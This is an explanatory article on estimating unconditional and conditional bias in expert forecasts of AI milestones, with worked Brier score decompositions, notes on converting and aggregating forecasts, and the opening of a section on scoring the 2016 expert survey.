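# Estimating conditional and unconditional bias in expert forecasts of AI milestones

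## Forecasts of AI milestones and how the Brier score marks them

A forecast of an AI milestone gives the probability that AI will do a specific thing, or reach a specific score on a test, by a specific date. Researchers collect these forecasts because governments and companies have to plan for AI systems that do not exist yet, and because experts disagree widely about when those systems will arrive. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, usually by calculating its Brier score. Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau to evaluate forecasts of rain, and described it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950).

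A single wrong forecast is weak evidence of bias, because a forecaster who gives each of ten events a 20% chance should expect about two of them to happen. Bias is a pattern in the errors over many questions. Unconditional bias is the average error, which shows whether the probabilities were too high or too low over the whole set of questions. Conditional bias is an error that changes with the probability given. For example, a forecaster's 90% forecasts may be too high while her 10% forecasts are too low.

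"Conditional" has a different meaning in "conditional forecast", which is a forecast of the form "if A, then B". *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*, an announcement from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a format in which a yes/no "parent" question is paired with a "child" question. Forecasters answer the child twice, once assuming the parent comes out "yes" and once assuming "no". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends "conditional questions" in this sense, such as how AI timelines would change under a different investment strategy. In "conditional bias", the condition is the forecaster's own number, so she can have a large conditional bias without ever answering an if-then question. Checking for it at 80%, for example, means taking all the questions to which she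 answered 80% and seeing whether about 80% of those events happened.

### Who makes the forecasts

Surveyed AI researchers are the largest group of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Expert panels are smaller and answer questions repeatedly. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) question experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy about once a month. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy, most of them from the top 2% in a given year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran. Open platforms take forecasts from anyone who signs up. One such platform, Metaculus, scores thousands of forecasters and publishes aggregates of their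 forecasts (Metaculus, *White Hat Forecasting Challenge FAQ*).

Knowing about AI is different from being good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting in general. Superforecasters earned their label mainly on geopolitical questions.

### Three forms of milestone question

In the simplest format, forecasters give the probability that a milestone will be reached by a fixed date. Respondents to the survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave the probability that a milestone would be "achieved and made public" within one, five and ten years. These answers can be scored without conversion, but how soon depends on the dates chosen. Grace and colleagues usually set theirs at 10, 20 and 50 years, so a researcher who answered in October 2023 may not receive a first score until October 2033, unless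 the milestone is reached sooner.

The wording of the event also affects how easily a forecast can be judged. Grace and colleagues count a task as done when it is "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. It is harder for a judge to establish whether a laboratory could have produced a result than to look up whether it has announced one, and questions about feasibility may never have a clear answer.

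In the second form, the survey fixes the probability and the forecaster supplies the date, by estimating how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Some respondents in each survey received this form.

The third form concerns a quantity, usually the best score of any AI system on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) at a given date. For example, Murphy and colleagues ask for the highest accuracy an AI model will have reached on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Each panelist gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The Metaculus question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?* covers four benchmarks.

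### Turning dates and scores into probabilities

A date for a given probability is one point on a curve that shows how likely the milestone is to have arrived by each future year. The curve never falls. Suppose a researcher gives 10% at 3 years, 50% at 8 years and 90% at 20 years, and an analyst wants to score her forecast at 5 years. The simplest method is to draw a straight line between the points on either side. Five years is two fifths of the way from 3 to 8, so the probability is 10% plus two fifths of the 40-point difference, or 26%.

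Grace and colleagues instead fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters that is often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers. For the researcher above, a gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4.77 years gives 13% at 3 years, 50% at 8 and 92% at 20, close to her answers without matching them. At 5 years it gives 28%. The two extra percentage points come from the analyst's choice of curve rather than from anything she stated.

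Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined this curve-fitting step. A two-parameter curve can pass through any two of a respondent's three points, but generally not all three. Earlier analyses chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability. Where the fit was poor, the curve tended to meet two points and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave 90% at 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski prefers flexible curves that pass through all three answers, although he found that using them changes the average over all respondents only slightly. The choice could matter more for scoring individuals, because milestones whose dates have already passed lie mostly at the near end of the curve, where a badly fitted 10% point distorts the probabilities.

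Benchmark scores are easier to handle. Suppose a panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the best score are 40, 55 and 70. She then gives a 75% chance to a score of at least 40, a 50% chance to at least 55 and a 25% chance to at least 70. For a threshold of 60, linear interpolation between 55 and 70 gives 42%. A threshold of 90 lies outside her answers, which imply only that the probability is at most 25%. A more exact figure requires an assumption about the tail of her distribution. An analyst who picks the thresholds should do so before the result is known, since a convenient threshold could make almost any forecast look good or bad.

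Scoring a group also requires choosing how to combine its members' answers. The mean of the dates is useless if a few respondents write "never" or name a year in the far future. Grace and colleagues used the mean of the probabilities at a given year, which avoids this problem. Adamczewski points out that the median of the dates and the median of the probabilities give the same curve.

Murphy and colleagues also ask what percentage of the panel will agree in 2030 that AI systems have a certain cognitive limitation. An answer of 30% is an estimate of the share of panelists who will agree, and it can't be converted into a 30% chance that the limitation will exist. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal raised a related problem with another of the panel's questions and recommended asking directly about the probability of progress, to separate respondents' beliefs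 about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

Conversion also cannot remove the effect of the question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for probabilities by fixed years and the other half for the years matching fixed probabilities. The group given fixed years predicted later arrival, as in earlier rounds of the survey, and the researchers do not know which version is more accurate. An analyst who pools the two groups, or compares one group's dates with the other's probabilities, may mistake an effect of the question for a bias of the experts.

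### The Brier score

With every forecast in the form of a probability, scoring is simple. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to question i and oᵢ its outcome. Zero is perfect. The worst possible score is 1, for a forecaster who was certain every time and wrong every time. Three invented forecasts show the arithmetic:

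| Milestone question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a stated professional exam by the date | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The best benchmark score reaches 60% by the date | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| AI proves a stated conjecture by the date | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.54, and dividing by the three questions gives a Brier score of 0.18. One question contributes nine tenths of the total. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so one surprising outcome can account for most of the score when there are few questions.

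The score of 0.18 in the example is better than two reference scores. The first is 0.25, the score of a forecaster who always says 50% and so is off by 0.5 on every question, whatever happens. The second is the score of a forecaster who gives every question the base rate, the share of questions in the set whose event happened. If the base rate is b, this forecaster scores (1 − b)² on a share b of the questions and b² on the remaining share 1 − b. The average is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b², which simplifies to b(1 − b). In the example, two of the three events happened, so this forecaster scores 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22.

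The second value is harder to beat, and it depends on the share of events that happen. It is 0.25 when half of them do, 0.09 when one in ten does, and just under 0.05 when one in twenty does. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, describes this quantity as the overall difficulty of the prediction task, and it doesn't depend on the forecasts. If a list is full of far-fetched milestones, anyone who forecasts 5% for every one will get a good score. So comparing raw scores between two groups that answered different questions means very little.

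No forecaster knows the base rate in advance. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here, while a forecaster who relied on a climate record of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22. Forecasters of AI milestones have no such record and could not have known the base rate when they made their forecasts, so its score serves only as a benchmark afterwards.

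The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.30 if she reports 100%, and 0.25 if she reports 50%. Reporting 70% gives her the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If the rule used the absolute difference instead, her expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty even though she is unsure.

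Published forecast scores do not all use the same scale. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a "Brier Index" used on ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast. The index runs from 0 to 100%, where higher is better and an uninformed guess gets 50%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score for forecasts of a number or a date, according to its *Scores FAQ*, and such scores are not comparable with Brier scores.

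### Equal scores, different faults

The Brier score is a single number, and quite different mistakes can produce the same one. Imagine 20 milestone questions, all worded so that "yes" means faster AI progress. Ten are easy milestones, of which eight happened. The other ten are hard ones, of which two happened. Four forecasters can tell the easy questions from the hard ones, and each gives one probability to every question of a kind:

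| Forecaster | Easy milestones (8 of 10 happened) | Hard milestones (2 of 10 happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs early | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Runs late | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Too bold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Too timid | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

The first forecaster expected AI to reach the milestones sooner than it did, so all her probabilities are too high. The second expected it later, so all his are too low. Both have an unconditional bias. The third and fourth are right on average, because their forecasts average 50%, the base rate, but they have a conditional bias. One gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and the other gives probabilities too close to the middle. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 would have had a Brier score of 0.16.

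These faults have different consequences for people who act on the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that a policy built on short timelines may prove premature, while waiting for certainty may leave society unprepared. A planner who relies on forecasts that run late will start too late. If the forecasts are too bold, the danger is in the very high and very low probabilities. A ministry that ignores every risk below 10%, for example, will be surprised more often than it expects. The harm from timid forecasts is less obvious. They make likely and unlikely events seem closer in probability than they are, which gives a planner less reason to prepare for the likely ones first.

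The biases also need different corrections, and the wrong correction makes the score worse. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast corrects the bias of the forecaster who runs late and lowers his score to 0.16. The same change raises the scores of the bold and timid forecasters from 0.17 to 0.18, and that of the forecaster who already ran early to 0.20.

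## What unconditional and conditional bias are

The forecasters whose forecasts were too early, too late, too bold or too timid all had a Brier score of 0.17, and each would have scored 0.16 without the fault. Splitting the Brier score algebraically into three parts shows where the extra 0.01 comes from in each case. The parts are the error due to unconditional bias, the error due to conditional bias, and the error that would remain even after the best straight-line correction of the forecasts.

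### Deriving the split

Let f be the forecasts and o the outcomes, each 1 or 0. The mean of o is the base rate. Let s_f and s_o be the standard deviations of f and o (dividing by N, not N − 1), and let r be the correlation between f and o.

The Brier score is the mean of (f − o)². The mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so

Brier score = (mean f − mean o)² + variance of (f − o)

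This already isolates the squared unconditional bias. The conditional bias is inside the variance, which expands to

variance of (f − o) = s_f² + s_o² − 2·r·s_f·s_o

Now plot the outcomes against the forecasts and draw the least-squares line. Its slope is the calibration slope on the linear scale, b = r·s_o/s_f. (In b(1 − b), the score of the base-rate forecaster, the same letter stood for the base rate.) Because r·s_o equals b·s_f, the last term of the variance is 2·b·s_f². The variance of the outcomes, s_o², is the sum of a part that the line accounts for, r²·s_o² = b²·s_f², and a part that it doesn't, s_o²(1 − r²). Substituting both gives s_f² − 2·b·s_f² + b²·s_f² + s_o²(1 − r²). The pieces containing s_f² form a square, and the result is

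Brier score = (mean f − mean o)² + s_f²(1 − b)² + s_o²(1 − r²)

The term s_f²(1 − b)² is the linear conditional bias. It is zero when the slope b is 1, because events given 80% then happen 60 percentage points more often than events given 20%, which matches the difference between the forecasts. With a slope of 0.5, they happen only 30 points more often, so the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope above 1, event frequencies differ by more than the forecasts do, so the forecasts are not extreme enough.

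The forecaster who was too bold gave probabilities 0.8 apart to events whose frequencies were 0.6 apart. Her slope is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and her conditional term is 0.4² × 0.25² = 0.01. The timid forecaster has a slope of 1.5 and a conditional term of 0.2² × 0.5² = 0.01. The other two have a slope of 1 and an average error of ten percentage points, so their unconditional term is 0.1² = 0.01. The remainder is 0.16 for all four.

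A bad slope worsens the Brier score less when the forecasts vary little. With a slope of one third, the score is worse by 0.04 for a forecaster who says only 20% or 80%, but by only about 0.001 for one who says only 45% or 55%.

### The same parts as a skill score

The names of the two biases come from weather forecasting. Murphy (1988), a meteorologist and not the Murphy of the LEAP panel, used them for parts of a skill score, which compares a forecaster with a simple reference. If the reference is the forecaster who always gives the base rate, whose Brier score is s_o², the skill score is 1 − Brier/s_o². Dividing each part of the split by s_o² and using b·s_f/s_o = r gives

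skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((mean f − mean o)/s_o)²

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means forecasts as good as the base-rate forecaster's, and a negative value means worse ones. Murphy called the unconditional bias "systematic" and the conditional bias "nonsystematic". The second label is misleading, since a forecaster whose 90% forecasts are always too high is making a consistent error.

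Without either bias, skill would equal the squared correlation, r². Murphy and Epstein, in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, therefore interpret r² as potential rather than actual skill. Correlation does not measure either bias, so a forecaster can have a high r and still score badly.

Dividing by s_o² also adjusts for how hard the questions are. In *External Correspondence*, a paper on decomposing the Brier score, Yates (1982) imagines two doctors making diagnoses. The first scores 0.13 on a group of patients where 10% have the disease, and the second scores 0.23 on a group where 45% do. The first doctor has the better (lower) Brier score, but she would have scored 0.09 by always saying 10%. Her skill is −0.44, while the second doctor's is +0.07.

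### Two sets of twenty forecasts

Suppose two forecasters each answer twenty milestone questions, giving 0.2 to ten and 0.8 to the other ten. Only the outcomes differ:

| | Too bold | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened, of ten at 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Events that happened, of ten at 0.8 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unconditional bias | 0 | −0.2 |
| Calibration slope (linear) | 1/3 | 1 |
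| Squared unconditional bias | 0 | 0.04 |
| Linear conditional bias | 0.04 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Skill | −0.12 | 0.24 |

The bold forecaster is right on average. Her probabilities differ by 60 points while the event frequencies differ by only 20, so the slope is one third and the conditional term is 0.3² × (2/3)² = 0.04. She would have done better by saying 50% every time. The other forecaster separates likely from unlikely events by the right amount, but each of his probabilities is 20 points too low.

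The unconditional bias is the gap between the regression line and perfect calibration at the mean forecast. The intercept, which regression software reports along with the slope, is the height of the line at a forecast of 0%. The two are easy to confuse, but in the bold set the intercept is 0.33 although the unconditional bias is zero.

### How reliability combines the two biases

Murphy had published an older and better-known split in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of it. The analyst sorts the questions into groups with the same forecast probability and calculates how often the event happened in each group. Then

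Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared difference between each forecast and the event frequency in its group. Resolution is the mean squared difference between the group frequencies and the base rate. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which equals s_o². The score is 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28 for the bold set and 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.16 for the low set.

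Reliability is 0.04 in both sets, although the two forecasters' faults are different. Siegert's derivation shows that reliability is the amount by which the Brier score would fall if the analyst replaced every forecast with the event frequency in its group. This replacement, which is possible only in hindsight, would lower the bold forecaster's score from 0.28 to 0.24 and the other's from 0.16 to 0.12.

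*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) faced the same ambiguity when 300 novices estimated the probability that pictured white blood cells were cancerous. Reliability was about 0.065 in all three groups at the start, which showed that the novices were miscalibrated but not how. The study therefore fitted a calibration slope on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The slopes were between 0.27 and 0.30, far below 1, and the novices' probabilities were only slightly too low overall, so their main fault was giving probabilities that were too extreme.

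Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, write that reliability "summarizes the unconditional and conditional bias in the forecasts". The exact relation follows from the least-squares line. At a forecast f the height of the line is mean o + b(f − mean f), so the gap between the forecast and the line is

(mean f − mean o) + (1 − b)(f − mean f)

Squaring this and averaging over the questions gives (mean f − mean o)² + s_f²(1 − b)², because f − mean f averages zero and the cross term disappears. The group frequencies may also lie off the line. A least-squares fit leaves deviations that average zero and are uncorrelated with f, so their mean square can simply be added:

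reliability = squared unconditional bias + linear conditional bias + curvature

Curvature is the mean squared distance of the group frequencies from the line. It is zero in both sets of twenty because each set uses only two probabilities, and a straight line can always pass through two points. With three probabilities, curvature can account for all of the miscalibration. Suppose there are ten forecasts at each of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the events happen 30%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. The mean forecast equals the base rate and the slope is exactly 1, so the linear split shows neither bias. Yet the forecasts of 0.5 are 20 points too high, the others are 10 points too low, and reliability is 0.02. A slope of 1 therefore rules out a linear conditional bias but not every error that varies with the forecast.

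The Brier score itself contains no separate curvature term because resolution equals r²·s_o² plus the same curvature. Subtracting resolution from reliability cancels it.

With all the forecasts in a single group, reliability equals the squared unconditional bias. Stephenson and colleagues calculated reliability for 4,928 outcomes of seasonal forecasts of sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific. It was zero with one group and rose as they used more groups. The forecasts were right on average, and their calibration errors showed only when the researchers looked at different probabilities separately. Some of the rise in reliability is expected in any data, because smaller groups have noisier frequencies.

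### Yates's covariance split

Yates stopped at the expanded variance and did not draw a line through the outcomes:

Brier score = s_o² + s_f² + (mean f − mean o)² − 2 × covariance of f and o

Yates called the squared unconditional bias "reliability-in-the-large". He regarded the covariance as central to forecasting skill. For yes/no outcomes, the covariance is s_o² times the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and the average forecast for events that didn't. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995), a study of forecasts by doctors, patients and patients' representatives, lists bias, slope and scatter as the main components of Yates's split.

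The Yates slope comes from regressing forecasts on outcomes, the reverse of the regression that gives the calibration slope. It equals the average forecast for events that happened minus the average forecast for events that didn't, and it reaches 1 only with perfect foresight. The product of the two slopes is r², the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so a forecaster with a calibration slope of 1 has a Yates slope of r², which is usually far below 1. Anyone who mistakes a Yates slope of 0.3 for a calibration slope will wrongly conclude that the forecasts are much too extreme.

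Yates's data contain such a case. He asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. The best forecaster had a Yates slope of 0.28. The covariance of forecasts and outcomes was 0.0637 and the variance of the forecasts was 0.0506, so the calibration slope was about 1.26, which is above 1 and therefore timid. The linear split divides the Brier score of 0.176 into 0.025 for unconditional bias, 0.003 for conditional bias and 0.147 for the remainder, so the average error accounts for nearly all of the bias.

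Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites Yates's formula so that no term can be negative:

Brier score = (s_f − s_o)² + 2(s_f·s_o − covariance) + (mean f − mean o)²

The score is zero only if the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, correlate perfectly with them and have the same mean. The variance mismatch (s_f − s_o)² is a poor measure of bias in any forecaster who falls short of this, because a calibrated forecaster has s_f = r·s_o and so has a mismatch whenever r is below 1. In the bold set, the calibration slope of one third shows that the forecasts are already much too bold. Yet their standard deviation is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the outcomes, so the mismatch adds 0.04 to the score, and making the forecasts bolder would reduce it.

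### Bias given the forecast and bias given the outcome

A test of calibration looks at outcomes given the forecast, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) formally defines reliability in the same way. Forecasters can also be assessed by looking at forecasts given the outcome, such as the probabilities they gave to events that happened. This shows discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (2002) treats these as two ways of reading the same data.

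Confusing the two commonly leads people to mistake calibrated forecasts for underestimates. A calibrated forecaster gives less than 100% to many events that go on to happen. If she gives 10% to each of a hundred milestones and ten of them happen, her forecasts are calibrated, even though her average forecast for those ten is only 10%. So if experts gave an average of 40% to the milestones that AI went on to reach, that doesn't by itself show that they underestimated AI progress.

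For a calibrated forecaster the average can be calculated. Among questions with forecast f, a share f of the events happen. The average forecast over all events that happened is therefore the mean of f² divided by the mean of f:

average forecast for events that happened = mean f + s_f²/mean f

It reaches 1 only if every forecast is 0 or 1. A calibrated forecaster who says 20% half of the time and 80% the other half gives an average probability of 68% to events that happen and 32% to events that don't.

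Brown analyses real forecasts of icing conditions for aircraft near large US cities. In the outlooks, issued 12 to 18 hours ahead, the mean forecast and the base rate were both 0.52, and events that happened had received an average forecast of only 0.59. With a standard deviation of 0.18, the formula gives 0.58 for a calibrated forecaster, so the low average is no sign of bias. The forecasts for one to eight hours ahead were too high, with a mean of 0.46 and a base rate of 0.35, an unconditional bias of +0.11. Yet events that happened had received an average forecast of 0.66, which on its own might suggest underestimation by a third.

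To estimate the unconditional bias, an analyst also needs the forecasts for events that did not happen. A list of AI's achievements leaves these events out, so checking old forecasts against it will make the experts seem to have underestimated AI, whether or not they did. Checking against a list of failed predictions will make them seem to have overestimated it.

### Which way "yes" points

A negative unconditional bias means that forecasters gave the events too little probability on average. For this to show that they underestimated AI progress, "yes" must mean faster progress on every question. Direction coding ensures this by replacing the forecast f with 1 − f and the outcome o with 1 − o wherever "yes" means slower progress. This reverses the sign of each recoded error but leaves its square, and therefore the Brier score, unchanged.

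The effect on the split can be drastic. In the set that was 20 points too low, suppose the ten questions answered with 0.8 had instead asked whether a benchmark would remain unbeaten. The same forecaster would have answered 0.2, and none of the ten benchmarks would have remained unbeaten. All twenty forecasts would then be 0.2, and four of the twenty events, or 20%, would happen. Unconditional bias and reliability would both be zero, so someone who underestimated AI on every question would appear perfectly calibrated, with the same Brier score of 0.16. Direction coding restores the bias of −0.2.

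Without the coding, the unconditional term measures a lean towards "yes". Suppose a forecaster adds ten percentage points to the probability of whatever a question proposes. If half the questions propose fast progress and half propose slow progress, her bias is +0.1 before direction coding and zero after it. Comparing the two figures separates her response to the wording from her view of AI. They can't be separated if every question asks whether AI will reach a milestone, because a lean towards "yes" and a belief in fast progress then produce the same errors. Yates allowed that a large average error may reflect either poor knowledge of how often such events happen or a response habit.

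Yates's basketball study shows why forecasts should be coded in a consistent direction. Each person picked a winner and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that the pick was right. Yates converted every answer into a probability that the home team would win. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, and the forecasters underrated them by an average of 13.8 percentage points. If he had instead coded the event as "the chosen team wins", the average error would have shown whether people were too confident in their picks, but not whether they underrated home teams.

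Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, faced this problem with geopolitical questions on many topics, where calling one answer "A" and another "B" is arbitrary. One partial remedy they describe is to code every question by whether the status quo ends, but this does not suit questions about quantities. Their general solution is to shuffle the labels many times and average the results. This works for comparing forecasters, but it destroys the information that direction coding preserves. With yes/no questions, random labels push both the mean forecast and the base rate towards 0.5. The expected squared bias is then the Brier score divided by the number of questions, whatever the forecasters believed.

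AI milestone questions usually have an obvious direction, in that some answers imply faster progress than others. This includes questions about quantities, where faster progress means a higher benchmark score or a lower error rate or cost. A question about which company will lead has no such direction, so it can count towards the Brier score but not towards an estimate of bias about the speed of AI progress.

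### How opposite biases cancel

Even with correct coding, two large errors can cancel out in a single average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of ten milestones for benchmark scores, seven of which happen, and to each of ten milestones for the use of AI in business, three of which happen. She underestimated benchmark progress by 20 percentage points and overestimated adoption by 20. In the pooled data, the mean forecast and the base rate are both 50%, so the unconditional bias is zero. Because she gave every milestone the same probability, there is no conditional bias either.

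Her Brier score of 0.25 still includes the errors. Within each group, 0.04 of it is squared bias and 0.21 is uncertainty. Pooling the groups counts the 0.04 as uncertainty, so her error looks like difficulty in the questions. The pooled bias is the average of the group biases, weighted by the number of questions in each group, so it can be zero even when the group biases are large. *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* (Richling et al., 2025) starts from a similar concern in weather and climate research, where forecast performance typically varies with time and place.

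Opposite biases on two kinds of question can also look like a conditional bias. In the bold set, four of the ten events at 0.2 happened and six of the ten at 0.8. The forecaster may exaggerate in general. But if the questions at 0.2 were all about benchmarks and those at 0.8 all about adoption, the same numbers could mean that she underestimates benchmarks and overestimates adoption at every probability. The forecasts and outcomes alone don't show which explanation is right, but the correction to her next forecast depends on it. If she gives 80% to a new benchmark milestone, correcting for boldness lowers it to 60%, while correcting for her underestimation of benchmarks raises it to 100%.

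## How to estimate the two biases from settled questions

An analyst with a list of settled questions first chooses which forecast to score, a choice that can change the result as much as any of the later arithmetic. She also recodes every question so that "yes" means faster AI progress. She then subtracts the base rate from the mean forecast to get the unconditional bias. Last, she examines how the event frequencies change with the forecasts to get the conditional bias.

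### Choosing the forecast to score

A question on a forecasting platform can stay open for a year or more, and forecasters may change their probabilities many times. The analyst can score the first forecast, the last one or an average over the whole period. First forecasts show the bias that someone planning well ahead would have faced. Last forecasts benefit from more news, so a small bias in them is poor evidence that the early ones were unbiased. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, scored the platform's aggregate when each question closed to new forecasts. Some questions close long before anyone knows the outcome, so even a last forecast may be a long-range one.

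The rule for picking which forecast to use from each question must not depend on the outcome. Taking the forecast from 30 days before the question settled breaks this requirement, because a milestone question settles when AI reaches the milestone or, if it doesn't, at the deadline. The rule always picks a forecast made 30 days before the deadline if AI missed the milestone, when a low probability is reasonable, but may pick one made many months before the deadline if AI reached it. This could make a calibrated forecaster look biased. Taking the forecast from a fixed number of days after the question opened avoids the problem.

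The analyst also chooses whether to use individual forecasts or a group forecast. If everyone answered every question, this choice matters little for the unconditional bias, because the bias of the mean forecast equals the mean of the individual biases. This equality does not hold for the conditional bias.

### Why averaging can make forecasts too timid

The average of several forecasts can have a calibration slope above 1 even when each forecaster's own slope is 1. Suppose AI reaches half of all milestones of some kind, and two forecasters each have one clue about each milestone. Each clue points the right way 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both forecasters are calibrated, so they say 80% when their clue is favourable and 20% when it isn't. When both clues are favourable, the odds in favour are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the average forecast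 is still 80%. When both are unfavourable, the average is 20% and the event happens 6% of the time. When the clues conflict, the average is 50% and the event happens 50% of the time. The averaged forecast therefore has a linear calibration slope of (0.94 − 0.06)/(0.80 − 0.20), or about 1.47.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) credits Hora, and Ranjan and Gneiting, with the general result that the plain average of probabilities tends to be underconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) traces this underconfidence to two causes. One is that people are cautious when they know they lack some of the evidence, as in the example. This caution is reasonable for an individual and may improve her calibration, but the group as a whole has more evidence than any member and should be more confident.

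The other cause is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95%, a forecast can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. If three people say 85%, 95% and 98%, their mean is 93% but their median is 95%, so the median avoids this problem. It doesn't remove the effect of missing evidence, though. In the example with two clues, the median is also 80%.

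Baron and colleagues correct both effects with one formula, which pushes a probability p towards 0 or 1:

corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. With a = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%. In the example with two clues, a = 2 turns 80% into the correct 94%. They also propose separating the causes by finding the best value of a for the mean and for the median. The median's value reflects only missing evidence, and the difference between the two values reflects the effect of the end of the scale. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) calls this kind of correction "extremizing" and describes it as the usual remedy for underconfident averages and medians.

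Group forecasts are not always timid. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best a was below 1, and according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the average can remain overconfident if the experts are overconfident and resemble one another. AI researchers who read the same papers may well be such a group. The analyst should therefore estimate the slope for the forecast that people will use, and should not apply a group's slope to its members.

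### Weighting questions that people update

Scoring an average over time requires deciding how much each day should count. Suppose two questions each had a forecast of 30% on every day they were open. AI reached one milestone after 10 days and had not reached the other when its question closed after 190 days. If every day counts equally, "yes" accounts for 10 of the 200 days, so the base rate is 5% and the unconditional bias is +0.25. If every question counts equally, the base rate is 50% and the bias is −0.20. A milestone question closes early if AI reaches the milestone, so weighting days equally tends to make forecasters appear to have expected too much of AI.

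Merkle and Hartman worked out the weights for a geopolitical tournament in which competitors updated their forecasts daily. With J questions, each daily forecast on a question open for n days gets the weight 1/(J × n), so every question has the same total weight and all the weights add up to 1. They proved that both Murphy's and Yates's splits of the Brier score still hold when weighted averages replace the ordinary ones. The split into unconditional bias, linear conditional bias and remainder also still holds.

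Merkle and Hartman's method also handles questions with different numbers of possible answers. They give questions with fewer answers extra dummy answers, whose forecast and outcome are both zero, so these add nothing to the score. For ordered answers, such as ranges of a benchmark score, they score the forecast probability that the result falls at or below each boundary, which gives a forecaster some credit for a near miss. They divide the question's weight among the boundaries so that a question with many ranges doesn't dominate the result.

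They applied this to four forecasting systems, with 76 questions and 8,968 daily forecasts per system. Two systems had nearly equal scores, 0.353 and 0.349 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, but for different reasons. One was the best of the four at separating events and the worst calibrated, and the other was the reverse.

The squared average errors were only 0.004 to 0.006, which is about what shuffling the answer labels alone would produce with 76 questions. Their 90% intervals come from the same shuffling, so they don't show how the results would vary with a different set of questions. For AI milestones, an analyst can use the weights without the shuffling.

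### The average error in the 2016 expert survey

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) is the best-known scoring of AI experts' forecasts. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey, an earlier round of the one that Grace and colleagues reported in 2024. Its milestones included 32 "narrow tasks" such as folding laundry, winning at StarCraft or writing a high-school essay. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore compared the median answers with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023.

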